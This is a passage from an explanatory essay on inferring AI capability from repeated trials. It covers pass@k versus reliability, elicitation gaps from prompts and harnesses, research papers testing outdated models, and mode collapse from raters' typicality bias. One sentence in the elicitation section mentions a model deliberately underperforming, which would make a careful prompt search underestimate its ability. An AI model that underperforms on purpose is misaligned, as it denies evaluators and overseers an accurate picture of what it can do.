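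| Failures in a row | Exact upper bound on success rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A system that succeeds on one attempt in four would still fail ten times in a row slightly more than 5 per cent of the time, so ten failures do not rule out that success rate at the 5 per cent level. Ruling out a success rate of 1 per cent takes about 300 failures in a row.

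It is easy to read too much into a short run of failures. Zhou (2026) calculates in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that a system that succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts would fail eight times in a row 66 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds on 1 per cent would do so 92 per cent of the time. Zhou applies this to reinforcement learning. When all eight of a model's attempts at a problem fail, training has nothing correct to favour, so the model can lose a rare correct method before it is ever rewarded.

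The number of failures a sceptic needs depends on the claim in dispute. Capability means reliable success, so a sceptic needn't show that the system never succeeds. Five independent failures are already good evidence that it doesn't succeed most of the time under the conditions tested. But failures limit the plausible success rate only for the tasks and the configuration (the model version, settings, tools and prompt) that the attempts were drawn from. Three hundred failures on casual prompts put no limit on the success rate with careful prompts, and if all 300 attempts were at the same problem, they limit the success rate only on that problem.

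### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who repeat tests use several measures, and a success rate of 5 per cent can look like almost nothing or like a real ability depending on which one they report.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. With a success rate of 5 per cent and 20 attempts, pass@k is 64 per cent and pass^k is practically zero. For a whole test, researchers average either measure over the tasks.

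Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, add coverage at a reliability threshold, the share of tasks on which a system's success rate is at least some chosen level, such as 80 per cent. They imagine two systems with the same average. System A succeeds half the time on every task. System B always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. Here they are next to System C, which succeeds 5 per cent of the time on every task:

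| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success (pass@1) | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Pass@20 | Almost 100% | 50% | 64% |
| Pass^20 | Almost 0% | 50% | Almost 0% |
| Coverage at 20% reliability | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Coverage at 80% reliability | 0% | 50% | 0% |

System C beats System B on pass@20, though most people would rather use System B. Dragoi and colleagues show why pass@k favours the less dependable system. Pass@k is a weighted average of coverage over every possible threshold τ, with weight k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. When k is 20, 88 per cent of the weight is on thresholds below 10 per cent, so pass@20 mostly measures how many tasks a system can do at least once in a while.

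Giving a model many attempts at each problem can reward guessing. Dragoi and colleagues used one set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got every problem right at least once in 8,192 attempts. Guessing at random among the 30 answers would have a 97 per cent chance of solving a problem within 100 attempts, so the perfect score is no evidence that the model could do probability. On a harder version of the test, the same model beat specially trained ones when all had very many attempts, but it fell far behind when Dragoi and colleagues counted only problems that a model solved at least 2.5 per cent of the time.

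Guessing explains much less of a high pass@k when the answer is long and a checker examines all of it. Nobody could write a working program of several hundred lines by guessing 30 times. A high pass@k on such tasks is better evidence of capability, provided the checker is sound and the answer wasn't in the training data.

### Repeated trials in 2026

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks in a test environment called Thinkingbox. A model might have to change a hotel booking, refund part of an order or give an employee access to a program. It talks to a simulated customer or employee, looks up records and follows the company's written policy. A script then compares the company's database with the correct result. The attempt fails if a required change is missing or wrong, or if the model changed something it shouldn't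 have.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed at least once in 20 | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but passed only 68 every time. GPT-6 Astra had nearly the same average, but it never passed 147 tasks and always passed 231. Kimi-K3 is therefore more like System A and GPT-6 Astra more like System B, a difference that their averages don't show.

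Some of the inconsistency comes from the test. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the customer, and its wording changes from one attempt to the next. An automatic check flagged about 6 per cent of its replies for unsupported claims, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they examined. Li and colleagues also count technical faults, such as a failed connection to the model, as failures. Such faults matter most for the strictest measure, which requires an agent to pass all 20 attempts at a task. If they spoiled 1 per cent of attempts, a perfect agent would meet that standard on only 82 per cent of tasks.

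Huang and colleagues found a similar gap in auditing. They gave agents the files of invented companies, an average of 179 per company, and had them fill in 45 workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record what they checked and concluded. Eleven models each attempted every workpaper eight times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 69 per cent of its attempts. It passed 87 per cent of the workpapers at least once and 44 per cent all eight times. If every workpaper had been equally hard for it, it would have passed only about 5 per cent all eight times, so some must have been consistently easier for it than others. Kimi K3 passed 58 per cent of the workpapers at least once but none all eight times.

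"Failure" overstates how badly many of these attempts went. A workpaper passed only if it met all of about ten criteria, and even the weakest model met 86 per cent of them on average. One wrong figure may matter a great deal to an auditor, so a strict standard makes sense for deciding whether someone must check the work, but it makes less sense for testing whether the model understands auditing. All but one of the models also ran at medium reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra's results show how much that setting can matter.

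There is no human score to compare with these. Auditors estimated that each workpaper would take them two to twelve hours, and too few finished the workpapers for Huang and colleagues to report an overall human accuracy. People would also score lower on such a measure than on average accuracy. Someone who gets a task right 95 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of getting it right 20 times in a row.

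### Recognising the good answer

The 64 per cent chance that a weak system succeeds at least once in 20 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. A student who asks for 20 essays and picks one at random still has a 5 per cent chance of handing in a good one. If the student instead recognises every good essay but also approves a tenth of the bad ones, only about a third of the approved essays will be good.

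Taking the most common answer from many attempts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30 per cent of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, and gives various other wrong answers the rest of the time. The right answer will almost certainly appear in 20 attempts, but as the number of attempts grows, the wrong answer becomes more certain to be the most common. Bay and Yearick found a large gap of this kind in the records of Llama-3.2-1B, which had attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. The right answer appeared at least once for 88 per cent of the problems and was the most common answer for 45 per cent. Choosing the most common answer was still more accurate than relying on a single attempt, which was right about 27 per cent of the time, but its accuracy had mostly stopped improving after 64 attempts.

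In some fields, a computer can recognise success. It can run a program's tests or, with Lean, a programming language for proofs, check every step of a mathematical argument. In these fields, a system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can be very useful, and the number of attempts mainly affects the cost. But a reader has to recognise a good essay, and that takes much of the skill that writing it was supposed to show.

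When a model gives many answers and only some are good, who deserves credit for a good one depends on how it was chosen. If an automatic checker picks the answer, the model and checker together can do the task, because anyone could run them without knowing the solution. If an expert reads 20 drafts and chooses the one that works, the expert has supplied part of the ability.

A model can sometimes act as the checker. Huang and colleagues gave ten models the same set of completed workpapers, 29 per cent of which met every criterion, and told them to find and correct any errors. That share rose to 62 per cent after Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the workpapers, but only to 33 per cent after GPT-6 Astra did. Reviewing can improve the work a lot, but it left many errors in place and made some workpapers worse.

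### How psychologists measure people

Work psychologists distinguish what people can do, their maximum performance, from what they usually do, their typical performance. Cronbach drew this distinction in 1960 for measures used to predict performance, and Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied it to performance at work itself in 1988. *Working Hard and Working Smart*, by Klehe and Anderson, gives three conditions for maximum performance: people must know that someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and work for a period short enough to stay focused. None of these conditions holds on an ordinary day, so results then depend on motivation as well as ability.

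Klehe and Anderson tested the idea on 138 students, who spent 90 minutes looking up the prices of computer equipment on two retailers' websites. The task was so tedious that eight other volunteers left early. The students tried harder under maximum conditions than under typical ones. Knowledge and skill then predicted their results better, and effort predicted them less well.

A poor result is stronger evidence about ability when everyone is trying hard, just as a mediocre essay in the earlier example counted 9.8 to 1 after skilled elicitation but only 1.4 to 1 before it. A language model doesn't get bored, but its reasoning effort can be set low, and a vague prompt may lead it to work on something other than what the user wanted. People who compare a chatbot's quick reply with a scholar's published article are comparing typical performance with near-maximum performance.

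Maximum performance is different from pass@k, however. A cashier's maximum is how fast they scan goods over a whole short period when trying their hardest, not the best of 20 tries. The nearest equivalent for a model is its average success after good elicitation. An employer may still care more about typical performance, because that is what customers get.

Research on creativity bears on the complaint that AI systems produce so much worthless material that their occasional good ideas must be luck. According to Simonton's equal-odds rule, the number of successful works people produce is proportional to the total number they produce. In *Scientific Creativity*, Simonton (2021) defines the creativity of an idea as its originality times its usefulness times its surprise, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A zero on any of them therefore makes the whole product zero, and most ideas score low. Thinkers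 also can't know beforehand which ideas will prove useful, so they have to sort them in a second step. On this view, a scientist who wants more good ideas must risk proportionately more bad ones.

The evidence for the rule is mixed. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, reanalysed data on 50 eminent American neurosurgeons and found that the data mostly fitted the rule. But the sample included only surgeons who had already succeeded, which excluded unproductive ones. Some of the 50 still earned far more citations per paper than others, which the rule allows as long as these differences are unrelated to output. Forthmann and Dumas mention "mass producers", who publish many papers that few people cite, and "perfectionists", who publish few papers, almost all of them highly influential.

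Friis-Olivarius and Christensen (2019), in *Not Quite Equal Odds*, found evidence against the equal-odds rule. They asked 154 students in Copenhagen to think of unusual uses for a newspaper, a pencil, a towel, a brick and a shoe, and trained judges rated each idea. If the rule held, students with more ideas would have had no better ideas on average. Instead, the number of ideas and their average quality were moderately correlated (r = 0.32). The link was strongest among students who scored high on the personality trait openness to experience, and absent among those who scored low. Thinking of uses for a brick for three minutes is very different from a career in science, and the study measured average quality instead of counting outstanding successes. Still, the result shows that the rule doesn't hold for everyone.

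None of these studies tested machines, so we can't use the rule to estimate an AI system's success rate. But for machines as well as people, a lot of poor work is, on its own, little evidence about whether its producer can do good work. A few successes are also little evidence of how good the producer is unless we know the number of attempts. A person who succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would probably never finish enough work to have a success, but a machine might in an afternoon. A person and a machine with the same number of good results can therefore have very different success rates.

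### Which measure supports which claim

Much of the argument about poor outputs comes from using evidence for one claim to support another.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| People who ask casually usually get good work | High average success on a fair sample of ordinary requests | Low average success on the same sample |
| The system can find a right answer now and then | Pass@k well above what guessing would give | Hundreds of failures, which put the success rate below 3/n |
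| The system has the capability | High coverage at a stated threshold, under some workable conditions | Low coverage on varied tasks, despite skilled elicitation |
| The system can work without anyone checking it | High pass^k in the configuration people will use | Repeated failures in that configuration |

Kimi-K3 can complete 94 per cent of the Thinkingbox tasks if it gets enough attempts, but it completed only 13 per cent of them every time. The share it can do reliably lies between these figures and depends on whether "reliably" means half the time, nine times in ten or better. That share also applies only to the settings that Li and colleagues used. Anyone who claims that Kimi-K3 lacks the capability for the remaining tasks would have to show that it still fails on them after a serious effort to get it to succeed.

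## How the version tested and the way it is asked limit the result

To show that a model still fails after a serious effort to make it succeed, we need some idea of how much difference effort makes. People were already arguing about this in 2020, when OpenAI gave outside users access to GPT-3, a base model that continued whatever text they typed.

### The nonsense questions of 2020

Kevin Lacker found that GPT-3 answered simple factual questions well, such as who was president of the United States in 1955, but answered nonsense questions just as confidently. The blog post *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* repeats some of his examples, in which GPT-3 replied that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. A commenter in the online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* complained that places like Technology Review and Wired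 kept linking to Lacker's post as proof that the model was stupid.

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that GPT-3 was continuing a conversation by predicting how the AI in it would talk, so users had to specify what that AI could and couldn't do. He added two examples and an introduction describing "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. With this prompt, GPT-3 rejected questions such as how many bonks are in a quoit.

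Cammarata hadn't tried many prompts and thought he might have been lucky, so *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a larger test with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 correctly rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The one nonsense question it answered was how to calculate the volume of a square, which people might also fail to recognize as nonsense. It couldn't have known the answers to most of the sensible questions it rejected, such as what Larry Page's email password is.

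These totals slightly overstate how well the prompt worked. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both examples in the prompt that began with "How" were nonsense. GPT-3 accepted the question only after the tester added two sensible "how" questions to the prompt. The totals also leave out eight sensible questions that the tester wrote to resemble the nonsense examples. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?"

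Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that prompts like this made GPT-3 separate ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. He took a later version of the prompt from the forum LessWrong and changed it to allow "I don't know" as well as an answer or "yo be real". GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to two odd but meaningful questions: whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis concluded from his very small sample that GPT-3 did better than chance but was "certainly not reliable".

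So Lacker's prompt had hidden the model's ability to tell most nonsense from most sense, but that ability was cruder than Cammarata's examples suggested. A prompt that makes a model reject more questions will always catch more nonsense, even if the model can't tell it from sense, so a tester also has to count the sensible questions the model rejects.

*Caliper* (2026) compares models on an easier and a harder version of questions about cause and effect. With a more structured prompt, the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small model, fell from 62.0 to 52.0 per cent on the easier version and from 56.2 to 48.4 per cent on the harder one. Because accuracy fell more on the easier version, the gap between the two narrowed from 5.8 to 3.6 percentage points, which would look like an improvement to anyone who saw only the gap.

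### Gwern's maxim

In July 2020 the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) reminded GPT-3's users that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He reported that when GPT-3 failed at a task, he nearly always found a prompt and settings that eventually worked, and he concluded that "the failure was mine".

Success under one set of conditions is enough to show that a model has an ability, while even a long run of failures may come from one bad choice of conditions. The commenter who complained about the use of Lacker's post gives an example. If a user turns off the randomness in sampling, GPT-3 always picks the most probable next token, so it can return the same wrong answer every time. Sampling several answers at random and ranking them might still find the right one almost every time.

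But the first half of the maxim is too strong, because a good answer can also come from luck, memory or a simpler ability. GPT-3 was often correct when it answered "yo be real", but Davis's questions suggest that it was partly responding to the oddness of the questions.

The second half is true if "prove" means proof beyond any doubt. But if it is applied without limit, no claim about capability can be refuted. Someone who claims that GPT-3 could diagnose rare diseases as well as a specialist can answer every failure by saying that a better prompt would have worked. They could say the same about a far weaker model, or about a program that picks words at random. Because the claim then fits every possible result, we can't use it to predict what the model will do.

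To keep what is useful in the maxim, we can ask anyone who thinks a better prompt would help to say beforehand what kinds of prompt and tool they will allow and how long they will search. They can then try the best prompt they find on new questions. If it fails, they should give up the claim for those conditions. Gwern's experience is a reason to expect that many failures would disappear in such a test, but he doesn't give a count of failures in his post or say how he checked the prompts that worked.

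The prompt also mustn't supply steps the model is being tested on. *STaD* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave models intermediate steps for problems in arithmetic, mathematics and reasoning about time. The models then solved more problems, which the researchers used to identify the steps the models couldn't do alone, rather than as evidence of improved capability. When the researchers replaced the supplied values with uninformative text, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to about 12 per cent in three models.

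### What better prompts and software add

Researchers use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a model shows in a given test and what it could show with better elicitation. The gap can be large: *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 per cent of a set of real software problems with little elicitation and 62.2 per cent with more.

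Starace ran his own experiment on GAIA, a set of questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. He gave five models the same questions with three different harnesses. The simplest, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. Another divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. The last has the model write a full plan before it uses any tools. These are the differences in accuracy between the best and worst harness for each model, in percentage points:

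| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 was right 56 per cent of the time with ReAct and 84 per cent of the time with the planner, actor and rater. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. Within the Claude family, this held only for the easier questions. More structure didn't always help. Haiku, the smallest Claude model, got only 22.6 per cent of the easier questions right when it had to plan first.

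The 28-point gap for Opus leaves out attempts that a software fault spoiled, and it shrinks to 14 points if those count as failures. ReAct also had different tools from the other two harnesses, which may explain part of the difference. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money, so the gaps might be different with it on.

Other elicitation gaps do shrink as models grow. Hu and Levy found that a model's word probabilities can show knowledge of grammar that its answers to questions don't. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports this gap for the base versions of Google's Gemma 3 models. In the languages with the most training data, it was 47 percentage points for the model with 1 billion parameters and 7 points for the one with 27 billion. These results probably differ from Starace's because a larger model can learn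 to cope with an awkward question format, but can't supply a web page that its harness never fetched.

A tester who tries only prompts can also miss an ability that a modest amount of training would bring out. Many requests, for example, are too vague to answer well, and a good human assistant would ask what the person wanted. According to *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), three frontier models asked a clarifying question for only 1.6 to 8.8 per cent of vague requests, and four open models did so even less often. Telling the models to ask made them ask more, but the improvement soon levelled off. Further training made one of the open models, Qwen3.5-27B, better at deciding when and what to ask. If a model underperforms deliberately, even a careful search for better prompts could give too low an estimate of its ability.

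### Revealing an ability or extending it

A better harness could raise a model's score by making it succeed more often on tasks it already sometimes solves, or by letting it solve tasks it never solved before. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first elicitation and the second expansion. To distinguish the two, they had Claude Opus 5 repeatedly rewrite the harnesses of smaller models without changing the models' parameters. They then compared pass@1, the average success rate, with the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

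On LawBench, where the model must predict the criminal charges in a legal case, the new harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's pass@1 by 25 percentage points. But the number of cases it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose by only 3, from 53 of 100 to 56, because it gained seven cases and lost four. About five-sixths of the gain in pass@1 came from cases the model could already solve sometimes with the old harness. GPT-OSS-20B with the new harness also beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B with the old one by 16 points on a single attempt, but the larger model solved more cases within 64 attempts.

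When the model could search for information, by contrast, the new software harness extended what the system could do on one question. The question, from a test called HotpotQA that requires combining facts from several passages, was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. With the old harness, Qwen3-8B used its second search to repeat the question, and in 128 attempts it never found the passage about the producer, George Litto. With the new harness, it searched for the name it had just found, reached the passage in 125 attempts, and answered correctly in 122.

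Such cases were too rare for the smaller model to match the larger one on hard questions. With the original harness, Qwen3-8B solved 71 per cent of the hard HotpotQA questions at least once in 128 attempts. With the two new harnesses that Kim and colleagues selected, it solved 71 and 73 per cent, while the larger Qwen3-32B solved 78 per cent with the original harness. None of the 40 harnesses from one optimisation run let Qwen3-8B match the larger model on these questions.

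Going from solving a case occasionally to solving it nearly every time matters to users, even if the improvement is called "elicitation". It is less clear whether the improvement should be credited to the model, because Opus 5, a much stronger model, studied the smaller models' failures and wrote the new instructions. Opus 5 didn't write answers to the test questions, but it may have supplied some of the method, as an expert's prompt can.

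The new harnesses could also be too specialised. Kim and colleagues chose one harness for LawBench and two similar tests, then tried it on three new text-classification datasets. With 64 attempts, the model scored 6 to 11 points lower on these with the new harness than with the old one. One of the new harness's prompts allowed several labels, because a criminal case can involve several charges. The harness used the same prompt for bank customers' messages, which each needed exactly one label, and the model lost marks by giving two.

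The scoring method alone can create an apparent gap between models. The standard scoring for HotpotQA requires the exact reference answer, so "Marcy Playground was formed first" counted as wrong when the reference was "Marcy Playground". Under that rule, Qwen3-32B scored lower on average than the much smaller Qwen3-8B. When Kim and colleagues accepted correct answers inside longer sentences, the larger model scored higher.

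### An estimate that assumes perfect choices

In *The Capability Frontier: Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) make a much larger claim about hidden performance. They tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks and calculated how well someone could do by choosing the best model for each question. This removed 54 per cent of the best single model's errors, averaged over the benchmarks. Asking every model ten times and keeping a correct answer if there was one removed 82 per cent, and raised average accuracy from 82.4 to 95.2 per cent.

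The 54 per cent assumes that the user knows in advance which model is most likely to get each question right. The 82 per cent assumes a judge that is free and never makes a mistake, as Fowler and colleagues acknowledge. For some benchmarks, the score depends mostly on this judge. Each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has four possible answers. If 21 models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 99.8 per cent of the questions, so the reported score of 100 per cent with one attempt per model is weak evidence of the models' ability. Asking every model ten times also cost about 55 times as much, on average, as using the best one once.

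All eleven authors list an affiliation with Martian, a company that sells model routing, software that chooses a model for each request. That is a reason to read the headline carefully, though the assumptions would be a problem whoever had made them. The results show that different models get different questions right, but not how much of the benefit a real user could get without already knowing the answers.

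### The models that researchers test

Better elicitation can't make up for testing an old model, and researchers often test old models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how often in *Frontier Lag*. They searched OpenAlex, a research database, for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 with terms such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" or "Claude", and found 112,303. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept the 18,574 papers that tested at least one named language model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. Most were in medicine or didn't fit any of the five main fields (medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning). Two people labelled a sample by hand to check the model's work.

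To compare models, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model tested from the score of the best model publicly available on the day of the test. When they couldn't find the test date, they assumed it was 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later.

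Across the 12,668 papers for which the gap could be calculated, the median was 10.45 points. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 17 per cent of the papers had tested the best model available. The gap grew by about 4 points a year while the frontier rose by about 12.5, so researchers were moving to better models, but more slowly than companies were releasing them.

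The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumptions:

| How the gap was calculated | Median gap in points |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 10.45 |
| Only the 746 papers that gave a usable test date | 3.52 |
| Undated tests assumed to be on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Undated tests assumed to be a year before publication | 3.83 |
| "ChatGPT" without a version counted as the best model ChatGPT then offered | 2.21 |

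Many papers say only "ChatGPT". Gringras and Salahshoor's main analysis counts this as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, even in papers from 2026. They checked 189 of these papers whose full text named the model. The assumption made the gap too large in 119 and too small in none. Correcting those papers left the overall median unchanged, but most papers with this problem couldn't be corrected. The median stayed positive under every assumption they tried, so the lag is real, but its size is uncertain.

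Readers often can't tell from the abstract which system a result applies to. An estimated 52.5 per cent of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than about the models tested, and this became more common over time. Of the papers with readable full text, 18.4 per cent gave the date of the test. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2 per cent of abstracts and 21.2 per cent of full texts made clear whether that mode was on. Only about 1 per cent of full texts reported every setting that applied.

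Gringras and Salahshoor tested a version of the idea that sceptical papers are sceptical because they used weak models, and found no clear evidence for it. Papers with negative conclusions were no further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor also warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They didn't repeat any of the studies with newer models, so they can't tell which conclusions would change. Some failures would probably disappear, and others might be just as common in the best models.

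Their remedy is VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting checklist that covers the exact model version, the date, the reasoning mode, tools, prompts, the number of runs and whether the conclusion matches the evidence. They propose that journals reject papers that omit any of three items: the exact version, whether the claim is about the best models or a particular class of model, and whether reasoning was on. Reporting all three would take about two sentences. Readers could then learn that GPT-4o mini failed at clinical diagnosis without tools or web search, rather than that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".

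### Free versions and public impressions

People outside research usually form their opinions of AI from the version they use, which is mostly a free one. Willison quotes the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who wrote in February 2026 that 90 per cent or more of OpenAI's users don't pay. According to Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026), Karpathy thinks many people base their view of AI on a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. In a CNN report carried by KRDO, Emily DeJeu, who teaches courses on AI in business at Carnegie Mellon University, called it "misguided" to judge what AI can do from free services alone. In the same report, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni compared the free version to an eager but inexperienced intern and the paid one to a seasoned intern.

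These are the impressions of people who know the field, not measurements of how the public forms its views. *In defense of not paying for AI* rejects the claim that free versions are more than a year behind paid ones, and argues that people can learn a lot about AI without paying. The gap changes whenever a company gives free users a better model.

"You only tried the free version" can become an excuse of the same kind as "you only tried one prompt". The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge calls it the response its author heard most often from AI enthusiasts in 2024, and rejects the idea that people don't pay because they don't understand what they are missing. Anyone with a subscription can check the excuse by giving the same request to the better model. If the answer is still poor, the version wasn't the problem. If the complaint is about what most people get from AI, the free version is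 the right one to test.

Access may not be the main obstacle. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) describes access to the best models as scarce and expensive, but adds that even where it is free, most people don't know what to do with it. OpenAI calls the difference between what its models can do and what people do with them a "capability gap". Evans suspects this is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't yet meet a clear need. He also thinks OpenAI is introducing advertising partly so it can afford to give free users its most powerful models. If free users get those models and still find little use for them, a weaker free version will no longer explain why.

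## Why default writing comes out conventional

Giving free users a better model won't necessarily give them less conventional prose. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee. Each time, it replies that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. Researchers call this mode collapse because the model keeps returning to the most typical answer (the mode) when many others would do.

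Much of the narrowing happens after pretraining. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu, who compared the later stages of training. Training on example answers preserved variety, and preference training then reduced it. After preference training, all of a model's sampled answers meant the same thing for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in the TruthfulQA test. That may not matter when a question has one true answer, but it is a problem when the task is to write jokes.

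### How raters' tastes narrow the answers

Zhang and colleagues put much of the blame on the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar things and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Raters with this typicality bias score familiar-sounding answers a little too high.

A base model's own probabilities give a rough measure of how familiar a text is, since pretraining taught it what people usually write. So Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

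r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, π_ref is its probability before preference training, and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which is the same for every answer to a prompt and makes no difference below.) Preference training looks for new probabilities π that earn a high reward without moving too far from the old ones. It maximises

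Σ π(y | x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

where the sum is over all possible answers and β sets the penalty for moving away. The same expression can be written as

−β Σ π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / [ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

Apart from a constant, this is −β times a standard measure of how far π is from a distribution proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). That measure is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. The best π is therefore proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). Putting in the biased reward gives

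π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp( r_true(x, y)/β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

If raters have any bias towards the familiar, α is positive and γ is above one. Among equally good answers, training then raises each answer's original probability to the power γ and rescales the results so they add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose a base model produces three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If α is twice β, γ is 3, so each probability is cubed. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.16, gives new probabilities of about 78, 17 and 5 per cent. The chance that two people who ask for a joke get the same one rises from 38 to 64 per cent. Without the bias, the probabilities would not change.

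The bias also suppresses answers that are better than the usual one. For the third joke to become as likely as the first, its true reward has to be higher by βγ log(0.5/0.2). That is γ times the advantage it would need if raters were unbiased, or three times when γ is 3. Next-word prediction, which Belcher blamed, supplies the obvious answer along with many others, and preference training then makes the obvious one dominate.

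To check that raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

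Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, however. One may be more probable because it is clearer, in which case the raters were right to prefer it. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because they use the average probability per token instead of the probability of the whole answer, and because γ depends on the developer's choice of β. The test supports the direction of the effect but doesn't measure its size.

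Some repetition has nothing to do with raters, because a model that learns from thousands of similar stories will write similar ones. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data that developers had used to train one open model after pretraining.

### Getting the other answers back

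If preference training only makes rarer answers less probable, a different request might elicit them. A model's most probable reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, but if it is asked for five jokes, each with its probability, the most probable reply is a varied list. Zhang and colleagues call the second kind of request verbalized sampling. In their coffee example, it produced "Cold brew is just coffee that took a gap year to find itself."

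They tried it on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. To score variety, they used software that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how different the lists were, with 100 as the maximum. People also rated how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Their average ratings are in brackets:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
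|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 11.4 (1.90) | 22.2 (2.74) | 30.0 (1.83) |
| Five at once | 18.3 (2.07) | 29.6 (2.76) | 58.8 (2.93) |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 (2.39) | 34.7 (3.06) | 62.5 (3.01) |

For jokes, nearly all the gain in variety came from asking for five at once, and mentioning probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or slightly worse than, asking a model for all the answers it could give. Whichever wording is best, people could get less typical answers by changing the prompt. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones.

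Variety is easy to produce if quality doesn't matter, since random words are varied. Zhang and colleagues found that the quality of the poems stayed about the same, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded them.

### Similar answers from different models

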